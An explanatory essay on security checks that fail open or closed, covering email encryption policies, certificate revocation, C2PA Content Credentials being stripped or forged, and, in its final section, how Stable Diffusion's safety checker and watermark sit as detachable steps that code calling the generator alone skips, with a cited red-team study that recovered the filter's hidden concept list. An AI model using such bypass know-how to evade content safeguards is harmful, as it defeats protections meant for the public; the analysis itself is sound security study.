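The STARTTLS standard prohibited failing closed. In a talk about their study, Durumeric and colleagues quoted its rule that a public mail server "MUST NOT require use of the STARTTLS extension" for local delivery. The rule was meant to keep mail flowing between old and new servers. In 2015, 18% of the popular domains with mail servers still did not support STARTTLS. If Gmail had required encryption, it would have had to hold back about a fifth of its outgoing messages.

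Requiring a valid certificate would have blocked far more mail. Only 0.6% of the popular domains had a trusted certificate for the domain in their email addresses. Another 34% had one for the name of their mail server, but this is weaker evidence because the sender looks up that name in DNS, the internet's directory of names. An attacker who forges the answer can direct the sender to a different server with its own valid certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found about 14,600 DNS servers giving out false addresses for major mail providers, though little legitimate mail passed through the servers at those addresses.

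Failing open made sense against passive eavesdropping. It let operators add encryption one server at a time, and by 2015 most of Gmail's traffic was encrypted. But the five most popular mail programs also sent messages in plain text whenever an attacker made encryption fail. Users could not request encrypted delivery or see whether their messages had been encrypted. Gmail later began marking messages that arrived without encryption or were about to be sent without it.

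### DANE and MTA-STS: making a missing offer an error

A sender can safely refuse to use plain text only if it can confirm that the recipient supports encryption. DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) provides this confirmation through DNS. The recipient's domain publishes a record that identifies its mail server's key and signs the record using DNSSEC, a system for authenticating DNS answers. A sender that finds the record requires TLS with the matching key and otherwise refuses to deliver. DNSSEC also authenticates the answer that no record exists, which stops an attacker from hiding the record.

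DANE's main obstacle is its dependence on DNSSEC. APNIC estimated that around 5% of domains used DNSSEC and noted that several large providers, including Gmail, did not support it.

MTA-STS (Mail Transfer Agent Strict Transport Security) avoids DNSSEC and works more like HSTS, in that the sender stores a policy. A domain announces in DNS that it has a policy and publishes the policy file over HTTPS. The file lists the domain's mail servers, says how long to remember the policy, and sets a mode. In "enforce" mode, the sender must not deliver unless the receiving server is on the list, supports TLS and has a valid certificate. In "testing" mode, the sender makes the same checks but may deliver even if they fail.

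Like HSTS, MTA-STS is vulnerable at first contact. If an attacker blocks the DNS announcement before the sender has stored a domain's policy, the sender cannot tell that the domain has one.

Few domains use MTA-STS. Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025), in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, examined about 87 million domains that receive mail and found MTA-STS records on 68,030 of them in September 2024, or less than 0.1%. The rate is higher among popular domains. *MTA-STS adoption*, by URIports, a company that hosts these policies, reports that 0.3% of the top million domains had a record in January 2024, 0.5% in January 2025 and 0.7% in January 2026. Only about 54% of those used enforce mode, so roughly four in a thousand popular domains had a policy telling senders to refuse unprotected delivery.

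The sender also has to check for a policy. Ashiq and colleagues obtained test results for 2,394 domains that send mail. Of these, 94.6% could encrypt, but only 19.6% checked MTA-STS and 29.8% checked DANE. Participants volunteered for the tests, so the rates among all senders could be lower. However, Google and Microsoft both enforce MTA-STS on outgoing mail, which covers a lot of messages.

MTA-STS is designed to make senders fail closed, but it often fails open when the recipient makes a mistake. Ashiq and colleagues found mistakes in 29.6% of setups, mostly in the web server that hosts the policy. Only 640 of the 20,144 faulty domains risked losing mail. For most of the others, senders could not get a valid policy and went back to treating encryption as optional.

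The 640 domains show how the stricter behaviour can stop mail from being delivered. In January 2024, the policies of 246 domains stopped matching the names of their mail servers. The policies were all in enforce mode, so senders that followed the standard should have refused to deliver. One company provided the mail service and another hosted the policies. Ashiq and colleagues found almost no mismatches of this kind when the same company did both.

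They also surveyed 117 mail administrators, recruited mainly from specialist mailing lists. Nearly half of those who had deployed MTA-STS and answered the question named operational complexity as the main difficulty, and most respondents with an opinion thought DANE was the better design. One respondent called MTA-STS "actively harmful" because it reduces the incentive to adopt DNSSEC. DANE is also easier to extend across a large provider's customers, because the provider can protect every domain that uses its mail servers by adding records for those servers, whereas MTA-STS requires each domain's owner to act.

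### Langley's case against checks that fail open

Browsers faced a similar problem with certificates. In the early 2010s, a certificate was often valid for several years. Anyone who stole a site's private key could use the certificate to impersonate the site until it expired. The certificate authority (CA) that issued the certificate could revoke it early, but browsers needed a way to check whether it had been revoked.

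A CA can publish a list of the certificates it has revoked, called a certificate revocation list (CRL). It can also report the status of individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). With OCSP, a browser asks the CA about a site's certificate while connecting and receives a signed answer, typically valid for a few days. If no answer came, browsers generally accepted the certificate anyway, which is called soft-fail.

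Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Chrome, argued in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his personal blog ImperialViolet, that this made the check useless. He compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the connection between the user and the site, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. Someone who can do that can usually block the browser's request to the CA too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

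The check also delayed the page on every normal visit, since a successful OCSP lookup took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. The lookup revealed to the CA which site the user was visiting. Google later disabled these checks in Chrome for most certificates.

Some attackers can intercept traffic to a site but not the user's connection to the CA, for example because they have hijacked the site's DNS records. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) argued that the check fails here too, because the attacker can supply an OCSP answer from before the revocation, which remains valid for days. Such an attacker can also get new certificates, because CAs verify ownership by looking at the site or sending an email to its domain.

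Langley accepted that soft-fail checks can help with signed programs. An attacker can email a malicious program without controlling the victim's network. But if the victim's computer checks whether the signing certificate is still valid, the attacker must also block that check, which is much harder than sending an email. A check that fails open is therefore useful against attackers who can't make it fail, and so is an AI filter that lets requests through during an outage.

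### The reply that a partial check still helps

CAs wanted browsers to keep checking for revoked certificates. Kirk Hall, a long-time representative of CAs, made their case in 2017 on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for certificates. He argued that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, users would be much safer if browsers acted on a "revoked" answer in the other 90%. He did not ask browsers to fail closed. Markham (2017) of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, replied in *Certificate lifetimes* by quoting Langley's seat-belt comparison.

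Hall's 90% figure applies to ordinary connections, where failures are more or less random. During an attack, the attacker can usually raise the failure rate to 100% with little extra effort. The reply is stronger when the attacker is careless, or when there is no attack and a site is still using a certificate that its CA has revoked.

GRC, a software company, defended soft-fail with a different argument, that a browser might download a CA's whole revocation list on a safe network and still have it when an attack came. ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) answered that browsers preferred OCSP, which covers only one certificate at a time. Windows downloaded a full list only after storing at least 50 OCSP answers for the same CA certificate. CAs also often split their lists, so the downloaded part might not include the site in question. Langley thought GRC's argument really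 supported sending lists to browsers in advance.

### The case against failing closed

Rejecting a certificate whenever the CA doesn't answer (hard-fail) would stop an attacker from getting past the check by blocking it. Langley opposed this as well. Hotel Wi-Fi often shows a login page over HTTPS while blocking other traffic, including traffic to the CA, so a hard-fail browser could not open the login page. OCSP servers are also sometimes unreachable when there is no attack, and each failure would look to the user like a broken website.

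Langley's most serious objection concerned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so that nobody can use it. If browsers failed closed, taking down one OCSP service would take down many of the sites that relied on it. OCSP services would become a new target for attackers, and he doubted that CAs could afford to defend them.

These services were very large by the time CAs began closing them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). OCSP services also had outages without any attack. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026) records 82 minutes of disruption at Google's CA on April 15, 2026. If browsers had used hard-fail, those with a recent stored answer could have continued, but others might have refused to open sites that used the CA's certificates.

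### Lists, stapled answers and short-lived certificates

Chrome replaced most OCSP checks with a list of revoked certificates that Google sends through the browser's update system. An attacker can defeat an OCSP check just by blocking it during the attack. Defeating the list is much harder, because the attacker has to block the browser's updates continuously from the time the certificate is revoked.

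The list was never complete. Google wanted to keep it small and hoped that CAs would mark their important revocations, but they mostly did not. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reported that the list covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, around 1%. In 2014, Langley estimated that a complete list might have to hold 35 million revocations within five years, about 300 MB of raw data, and he was not sure it would be worth the resources.

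Mozilla's CRLite system covers all revoked certificates. It uses Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates CAs issue. Because these logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can build a compact filter that matches the revoked ones, find any valid certificates the filter flags by mistake, and add a second filter to correct those mistakes. Firefox downloads an average of 300 kB a day and checks each certificate on the user's computer.

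Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median TLS handshake time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. In August 2025, Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA verifies only control of the domain. For these certificates, Firefox no longer needs a rule for what to do when a CA does not answer.

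In another approach, called stapling, the website fetches the OCSP answer and includes it in the TLS handshake. This saves the browser a request and keeps the CA from learning who visits the site. It doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen key, who can leave the answer out and rely on the browser to fail open.

"Must-staple", a certificate entry that requires the browser to refuse the connection unless the server includes an OCSP response, was meant to close this gap. The CA's signature covers the entry, so an attacker can't remove it. Must-staple also avoids the first-visit gap in HSTS, because the browser receives the rule with the certificate. An attacker could still reuse an old response, but only until it expired.

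Few sites used must-staple. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains that must-staple had not gained wide browser support after many years, and that popular web servers handled stapling in ways that could take a site offline. Sites that used must-staple also depended on their hosting company to keep stapling. When WordPress VIP dropped stapling, its *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) warned that certificates with the must-staple entry would no longer count as valid. The company had first checked that none of its active customers used one.

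Short-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation. If a certificate lasts six days, someone who steals its key can use it for six days at most. Browsers already reject expired certificates, so users need no new software. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made revocation optional for certificates that last no more than ten days, or seven days if the CA issued them on or after March 15, 2026.

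Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours to anyone who wants them, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, but most sites still use longer ones. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says that the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days and that an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029. Someone who steals a certificate's private key could still do a lot of damage in 47 days, so browsers will continue to need revocation lists.

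A site with six-day certificates has to renew them at least every six days and becomes unreachable if one expires before renewal succeeds. On December 5, 2026, Google Trust Services listed an incident, two days old and still active, affecting the interface that sites use to request certificates. A site with six-day certificates has much less time to wait out such a problem than a site whose certificate has weeks left.

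### The end of OCSP

The same 2023 ballot made OCSP optional for CAs and required them to publish CRLs instead. CAs voted for it by 28 to 1, and Google, Mozilla and Apple all supported it. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. Aas gave privacy as the main reason, because a CA that answers OCSP requests learns which sites people visit and a government could force it to keep records.

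HARICA (2026), a Greek CA, announced that from March 2, 2026, its new web certificates would no longer include an OCSP address, with some exceptions. Google's CA planned to drop OCSP from most of its certificates in 2025, but delayed this to May 1, 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025). The CA's status page still listed an OCSP service in December 2026. Microsoft also kept its service and planned to move it to new infrastructure by March 2026, according to an incident report in Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

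The change affects other software more than browsers. Before the vote, Thayer (2023) noted in *Discussion Period Begins* that the volume of OCSP traffic suggested many programs still relied on it. According to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*, most software that uses OCSP fails open, so it would keep working without an answer. But if such a program has no other way to check for revocation, it will now accept revoked certificates from these CAs without showing an error.

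### Critical extensions

Browsers that did not support must-staple ignored it. RFC 5280, the 2008 standard for internet certificates by Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, includes a flag designed to prevent this, which marks an extension (an additional field in a certificate) as critical. Software may ignore a non-critical extension that it doesn't recognise, but it must reject the whole certificate if it finds a critical extension that it doesn't recognise or can't process.

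The flag lets a CA decide in advance how old software will treat a new extension. An attacker can't change the flag without invalidating the CA's signature. The rule is stricter than the one for critical chunks in PNG files, where a program only has to warn the user. However, an attacker who can get a different certificate without the extension avoids the rule.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper used this strictness when they specified Certificate Transparency in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, a CA can submit a nearly identical draft to a public log. To prevent anyone from using the draft as a real certificate, the CA adds a critical "poison" extension that browsers deliberately do not support. Any program that follows the standard therefore rejects the draft.

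Refusing to connect when a new protection is unsupported drives away users. If CAs had marked must-staple as critical, browsers that didn't support it would have refused to open the sites that used it. Site owners would have lost visitors every day to guard against a rare theft. CAs left must-staple non-critical, so those browsers opened the sites without the protection.

The industry also weakened an existing rule for the sake of compatibility. The name constraints extension limits the domains for which a CA can issue certificates. A company with its own constrained CA could issue certificates for its own websites but not for a bank's. RFC 5280 requires this extension to be marked critical, since software that ignored it would accept a certificate the company issued for the bank. But some widely used software did not support name constraints and rejected these certificates, so the industry's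 rules let CAs leave the critical flag off until support improved. That software could then connect, but it did not enforce the limit.

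## Content Credentials: signed metadata lost when files are uploaded

Content Credentials, the labels that OpenAI and other companies attach to AI-generated pictures, rely on the same type of certificate as HTTPS websites. C2PA (2025) describes its goal as global "opt-in" adoption, so cameras, editing programs and websites don't have to support them. A label is useful only if it is still attached when the file reaches someone whose software checks for it, and social media platforms often remove it.

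### How a manifest works

The signed record that a program attaches to a file is called a manifest. An AI image generator that supports the standard creates one like this:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture. C2PA's implementation guidance requires at least one that describes an action, such as creating the file or opening it for editing. For new content, the generator also has to state the type of source, in this case an AI model.
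2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it in another assertion. A hash is a short value calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different one. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the manifest.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a summary called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate containing the matching public key.

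In simplified form:

*h* = hash(picture)

*claim* = the hashes of all the assertions, including the one that contains *h*

*signature* = sign(private key, *claim*)

The signature covers only the claim, but this is enough to protect everything else. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches *h*. If they also replace *h*, the assertion containing it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then update the claim, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one without the private key. C2PA calls the link between *h* and the picture a "hard binding".

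When someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. The World Privacy Forum's technical review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, describes the intended result as an ongoing chain of records that travels with the file.

Anyone can generate a key and sign a claim, so a verifier also needs to know which signers to trust. C2PA publishes a trust list and runs a conformance programme that vets products before they can appear on it. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains in an FAQ that only hardware and software tools now sign manifests. A publisher that wants to put its name to a picture adds an identity statement signed with a second certificate, which verifiers can check against IPTC's list of verified news publishers.

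The table below lists results a verifier can reach. Its categories follow IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, part of Metawatch, a project that checks images on websites. The row for files that have no manifest is an addition.

| Result | What the verifier found | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The signature, certificate and hash all pass | Nobody has changed the file since the tool signed it |
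| Modified | The signature passes, but the picture does not match the hash | Someone altered the picture, or a website compressed it again |
| Expired | The signing certificate has run out | The file may be genuine, but the verifier cannot confirm it |
| Untrusted issuer | The certificate is not on the trust list | A legitimate tool is missing from the list, or a stranger made the certificate |
| No credentials | There is no manifest | The file never had one, or it lost it |

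A "valid" result means that a trusted tool signed these statements about this exact file. It doesn't mean that the statements are true.

### Why a signature does not reveal removal

Every check in the table except the last starts from the manifest. Without it, the verifier has no hash to compare or signature to test, and the file is an ordinary picture. According to C2PA's security documentation, the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. Paquin (2025), a provenance researcher, compares Content Credentials to clothing labels, which people can also remove, leave out or fake.

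TLS can detect a deleted field because the browser and the server can compare records of the handshake. Pictures can't be checked this way because the tool that signed a picture has no contact with the person who opens it, perhaps years later. A stored policy like HSTS is also hard to apply to pictures. A browser looks up an HSTS policy by the name of the site, but a picture's link to its signer is in the manifest. If the manifest has been removed, the verifier can't find the signer's policy.

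A publisher's own website is an exception, because the browser knows which site it is visiting. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts. A verifier could in principle store a rule that videos of these broadcasts on the broadcaster's site always have a manifest, and treat a missing one as an error. The rule would not help with copies on other sites.

Older image software skips the manifest in a JPEG file, much as it does in a PNG. The manifest sits in an "application segment", and programs display the picture without reading application segments they don't recognize.

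A website that resizes an uploaded photo usually decodes it into pixels and writes a new file from them. The new file does not contain the Content Credentials manifest unless the software is written to copy the metadata.

This problem is older than C2PA. IPTC (2016) uploaded photos with unsigned metadata, such as captions and copyright notices, to 15 social media sites. Ten removed at least some of it from downloaded copies, and only Behance did well at both keeping and displaying it. In some cases the metadata disappeared only when the site rescaled the picture. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality-control staff might not know this was happening.

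Signed metadata is harder to preserve than a caption. If a website resizes a photo and copies both to the new version, the caption is still accurate, but the signed manifest no longer matches the picture, so a verifier reports the picture as modified. To avoid this, the website needs a certificate and a suitable tool, and it has to sign a new manifest recording the resizing for every size of every picture it serves. Dropping the manifest takes no work and triggers no warning, so a website that isn't committed to the standard has good reason to drop it.

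### The Washington Post's test

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters tested how platforms treated a labelled AI video (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They generated a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip to eight major platforms with the default settings.

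None of the eight platforms kept the credentials or gave users another way to see them. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the clip's origin. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in the video's description, which viewers had to click to see.

Several of the companies responsible had helped develop or promote the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok was a general member. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video.

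The Post used only one clip, so its test is weak evidence about photos or other file types. The test also can't show whether a platform read the credentials before deleting them. But the result was the same on all eight platforms, so a fault at one company is unlikely to explain it.

The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark, so its videos were unlabeled even before they were uploaded.

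### Indicator's audits

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, audited how platforms label AI-generated content in October 2025 and again in March 2026. According to IPTC's summary (2026), the second audit found some progress, with LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelling all the images and videos from OpenAI's models.

Platforms labelled other companies' images less often, largely because companies record that an image is AI-generated in different places. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA manifest, while Meta uses a simpler, unsigned IPTC metadata field. Instagram appeared to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, so it recognised some of Meta's images. LinkedIn appeared to do the reverse. It labelled every image from OpenAI and Google but missed Meta's. TikTok and YouTube also missed Meta's images.

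Pinterest was the only platform that seemed to read both kinds of metadata, but it detected OpenAI's manifests and not Google's. The two companies used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Google's manifests were more complex. As in other cases, the software ignored a protection it was not built to recognise, but here the software was new and supported an earlier or simpler form of the same protection. Pinterest showed no label and did not warn users that it had found a manifest it could not interpret.

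These differences also suggest that the platforms were reading metadata rather than analysing the pictures. A detector looking for visual signs of AI would have no obvious reason to recognise every Google image but no Meta image. If the platforms were reading only metadata, the labels depend entirely on that metadata surviving until the upload.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. This would help platforms that read only one of them, but not platforms that read neither.

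*Digital Provenance*, a technology assessment by Rubinlake, cites a third test, from June 2026, in which AI Identifiers found that only three of nine major platforms took in signed files automatically. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation steps or older content systems that strip metadata.

### Removed, read and removed, or kept but not shown

Platforms can fail to pass on Content Credentials in several ways, with different effects on viewers and on people who want to investigate a file.

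| What happens to the manifest | What an ordinary viewer sees | What a person can check after downloading the file | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removes it and shows no label | An ordinary picture or video | Nothing | Seven of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test |
| The platform reads it, shows a label and removes it | The platform's label | Nothing | LinkedIn's images |
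| The website keeps it but does not show it | An ordinary picture | The full signed record | Signed images on news sites |

LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin on images with valid credentials. Clicking it shows which tool made the image and who owns the signing certificate. But IPTC found that the image LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest, so users can't check the signature in a verifier and have to trust LinkedIn's reading of it. If someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read.

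Most people scrolling through a feed would probably get more from LinkedIn's pin than from a hidden manifest, but a journalist tracing a picture would be better off with the manifest. C2PA's design lets a platform display the information and also leave it in the file.

Even when a website keeps the manifest, readers usually don't know it is there, because browsers don't display Content Credentials by default. Readers need an extension or a separate verification site to see them. In June 2025, the photography news site PetaPixel published *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, which described two weeks of using a Chrome extension from the software company Digimarc that checks images for credentials. PetaPixel found the extension "mostly useless" and blamed the disjointed adoption of the standard, not the extension.

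### Why platforms remove metadata

None of the platforms explained the missing credentials to The Washington Post. Google said adoption would take time, LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond. The reasons below are therefore general ones for removing metadata and may not have applied to the Sora clip.

Platforms re-encode nearly everything users upload to fit different screens and connection speeds. Removing metadata makes each file a little smaller and is also normal practice. Older implementation guidance from C2PA recommends against removing a manifest completely unless the file links to a copy stored elsewhere. But according to the same guidance, many publishers, including the New York Times, strip metadata from images, and the working groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats encourage this.

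Privacy is a more serious reason to remove metadata. Photo metadata can reveal where and when someone took a picture, and sometimes who took it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group. A documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The signed metadata could expose her even though she did not use AI.

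IPTC advises news publishers to strip existing C2PA metadata before publication and sign a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for. It calls this "clean slate stamping". The C2PA standard also lets publishers delete individual assertions, such as a location, but IPTC says many tools don't support this well yet. Clean slate stamping gives readers the publisher's signature but removes the camera's record of the picture.

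Social media platforms could also delete personal details and sign a shorter manifest that kept the statement about AI. Privacy therefore doesn't justify removing the whole label from a video like the Post's, where the phrases the reporters quoted identified a technology and a company, not a person. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. He may be underestimating the work of signing billions of resized files, but his claim is harder to dispute for a company like LinkedIn, which already reads the manifests. Laws in California and elsewhere are also starting to pressure the platforms.

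### Why verifiers cannot fail closed yet

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that the wider community supporting Content Credentials has more than 6,000 members and affiliates. Yet few images on the web seem to have Content Credentials. In IPTC's Metawatch crawl of July 1, 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest.

Most of the sites where Metawatch found manifests were news sites, in countries including Kazakhstan, Chad, Nepal and Japan. IPTC doesn't explain how it selected the sites, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole web or for social media. It may overstate news sites' use of manifests, since four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, where IPTC signs the pictures in its blog posts. The share was 0.09% in May, but the increase since then is only 11 images.

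Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture. IPTC says such mismatches typically happen when a delivery network re-encodes the file.

A verifier that failed closed by treating every missing manifest as suspect would have flagged 6,830 of these images, or 99.8%. Such a warning would tell readers almost nothing. Suppose that 99.8% of genuine photographs have no manifest, and that no AI-generated picture has one either. Finding no manifest would then multiply the odds that a picture is AI-generated by

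1 / 0.998 ≈ 1.002.

The odds barely change even in this case, the most favourable for the warning. In practice they might move the other way. OpenAI signed six of the 15 manifests in the sample, and no camera maker signed any. If AI companies label their pictures more often than photographers do, a picture without a label is slightly less likely to be AI-generated.

IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will eventually suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Chrome could plan warnings for sites without HTTPS because most sites already had it, but Content Credentials are nowhere near that common. World Privacy Forum notes that missing metadata can count against a file's trustworthiness, which would hurt people who leave it out for their own safety. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University who has studied AI labels, told the Post that in a "potential dystopia" people would have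 to mistrust all photos and videos until someone authenticated them.

Failing closed is more realistic within a single organisation. Canon, for example, sells cameras with an authentication system meant for news organisations. A newsroom that gave these cameras to all its staff could reject any staff photo that arrived without a manifest, because it would know that every staff photo should have one. A member of the public looking at a random picture does not know whether to expect a manifest.

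### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA also provides a way to find a manifest after someone has removed it from a picture. The publisher keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links it to the picture through a "soft binding", which can still work after the file has changed. The binding is either a watermark that carries an identifier or a fingerprint, which is a value that software computes from the picture's general appearance. A slightly altered copy of the picture produces a similar fingerprint. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the picture, but the publisher has to store the fingerprint in the repository.

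When a verifier finds no manifest in a file, it can look for a watermark or compute a fingerprint and use the result to retrieve the stored copy of the manifest from the repository. The hash in the manifest normally won't match the file, because the website has re-encoded the picture. The verifier can still check the manifest's signature, but it has to rely on the soft binding (the watermark or fingerprint) to link the manifest to the picture. IPTC suggests also storing a small copy of the original picture, so that a person can compare the two.

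The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe founded to promote the technology, calls this combination "Durable Content Credentials". A January 2025 guidance sheet from the National Security Agency and partner agencies, published by the US Department of Defense, also describes it.

According to IPTC, soft bindings can survive cropping, rotation and screenshots, but not reliably. Detectors miss some watermarks and sometimes report ones that aren't there. Microsoft considers a watermark linked to a manifest a good way to recover lost provenance, but does not think fingerprints can support high-confidence results. A fingerprint match shows only that the software rated two pictures as similar.

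The repository's operator must pay for it for as long as anyone might want to check a picture. Verifiers also need to know which repository to query. Companies keep most watermarking methods secret because publishing them would make the marks easier to remove, so no single detector works for all of them. IPTC says the standard currently requires a verifier to query every registered watermarking system. One proposal is to add a second, openly documented watermark that identifies the right system. Adobe's TrustMark could serve this purpose, but because its design is public, IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss.

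The lookup has some of the weaknesses of OCSP, the online check for revoked certificates. Each check depends on an outside service, whose operator may learn which pictures people look up. If the repository is down, a verifier that fails open will report no credentials, the same result it gives for a picture that never had any. But the lookup doesn't make matters worse, and it is well suited to the most common problem, where a website drops the manifest with no intent to deceive.

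### Nikon: a valid signature on a false picture

Stripping leaves a real photo or an AI-generated image without its label. In September 2025, a researcher demonstrated the opposite failure, a false label, with Nikon cameras that supported C2PA. According to SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline*, a flaw in the cameras' firmware let the researcher obtain a valid signature on an AI-generated image. The cryptography worked as intended, so a verifier could confirm that the camera had signed the image but not that the signed claim was true.

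Nikon responded by revoking every C2PA certificate it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on genuine photos its customers had already signed. Nikon had no easy way to separate the signatures on genuine photos from those on fakes, because a certificate that had signed a fake would look like any other. Its customers were no worse off than photographers who had never signed their pictures, except that some may have been relying on the signatures.

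Revocation protects viewers only if verifiers check for it. Web browsers took many years to get this check right. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent analysis, found that some C2PA verifiers accepted manifests signed with certificates known to be compromised. Revocation can therefore discredit genuine photos in one verifier while leaving a forgery "valid" in another.

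A manifest can contain a false statement even without a flaw in a camera. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a picture can have both a valid manifest recording a human author and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither considers the other's result. A platform that reads only the manifest would present the picture as human work. Comparing the two results would expose the contradiction, but the software would then need a rule for which result to trust.

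### The dispute over C2PA's security claims

Critics argue that Content Credentials can't deliver the security that supporters have promised. RAND, a US research organisation, made this case in its commentary *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which Rubinlake cites as a warning. In a shorter April 2026 paper on the C2PA specifications, Golaszewski and colleagues judged the approach promising but not yet reliable enough for journalism or legal evidence.

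Supporters of the standard have answered such objections in general terms. On stripping, IPTC's FAQ says the metadata is "removable by design". Many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata, and forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and take control away from users. As noted above, C2PA's documentation never promised protection against removal.

This is a fair defence of the specification but a weaker one of what companies told the public. The Post reported that technology companies had pledged to give each fake video a "tamperproof" marker and had offered the system to regulators as a safeguard. Content Credentials are tamper-evident, which means a verifier can detect changes to a manifest that is still there. Anyone who expected every AI-generated video to arrive with a label would have been wrong on all eight platforms the Post tested, and this failure did not require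 a flaw in the cryptography.

IPTC says that recent versions of the standard have fixed security flaws in earlier ones, for instance by requiring a secure timestamp that shows when a tool signed a file. It adds that NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries have reviewed the underlying technology, and links to a broad NIST overview of ways to deal with synthetic content and to the agencies' guidance sheet. Both documents are useful endorsements of the general approach, but neither is a detailed attempt to break the protocol. Golaszewski and colleagues came closer to that, and their longer analysis also led to changes, some of which C2PA adopted in version 2.3.

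The standard is therefore improving, partly because of its critics, but the cameras and programs people use can lag behind it. IPTC notes that Leica and Nikon have sold cameras built on older versions of C2PA. Participants at a June 2026 event described by Tech Policy Press also said the standard was hard to implement. C2PA can correct a rule in its specification within months, but for years verifiers will receive files from the older cameras and have to decide whether to accept them.

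## Watermarks and image safety checkers: protections added as separate steps

A watermark can outlast a manifest because it is part of the picture, sound or text. Someone who copies a paragraph or takes a screenshot often copies the mark too. But some component has to add the mark, and whoever runs the model may be able to leave that component out. Developers can add a watermark in a separate step after generation, or build it into the procedure that picks the model's next word or into the model's weights.

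### Stable Diffusion: a generator with two detachable protections

Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. Anyone could download the weights and run the model at home. The developers also published a reference script, which worked in this order:

1. The model generates a picture from the user's text.
2. A safety checker looks for sexual content in the picture.
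3. A watermarking program adds an invisible mark, so that others can identify the picture as machine-made.
4. The script saves the picture.

The generator completes the picture in the first step, before the safety check and watermarking. Software that calls only the generator therefore produces the same picture, unchecked and without a watermark, and otherwise works normally.

The checker relies on CLIP, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers (an "embedding") representing its content. The developers stored embeddings for 17 unwanted concepts. The checker flags a picture with embedding *e* if, for any concept *i*,

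cos(*e*, *c<sub>i</sub>*) > *t<sub>i</sub>*

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the stored embedding, *t<sub>i</sub>* is a threshold set by hand, and the cosine measures how similar the two embeddings are. In Diffusers, a widely used software library from the AI company Hugging Face, the user then gets a black image.

The documentation for version 1.4 of the model says that the model is intended to be used with this checker, and that the developers hid the list of concepts to make the checker harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues (2022) worked out the concepts anyway in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, and found that the checker ignored violence and gore.

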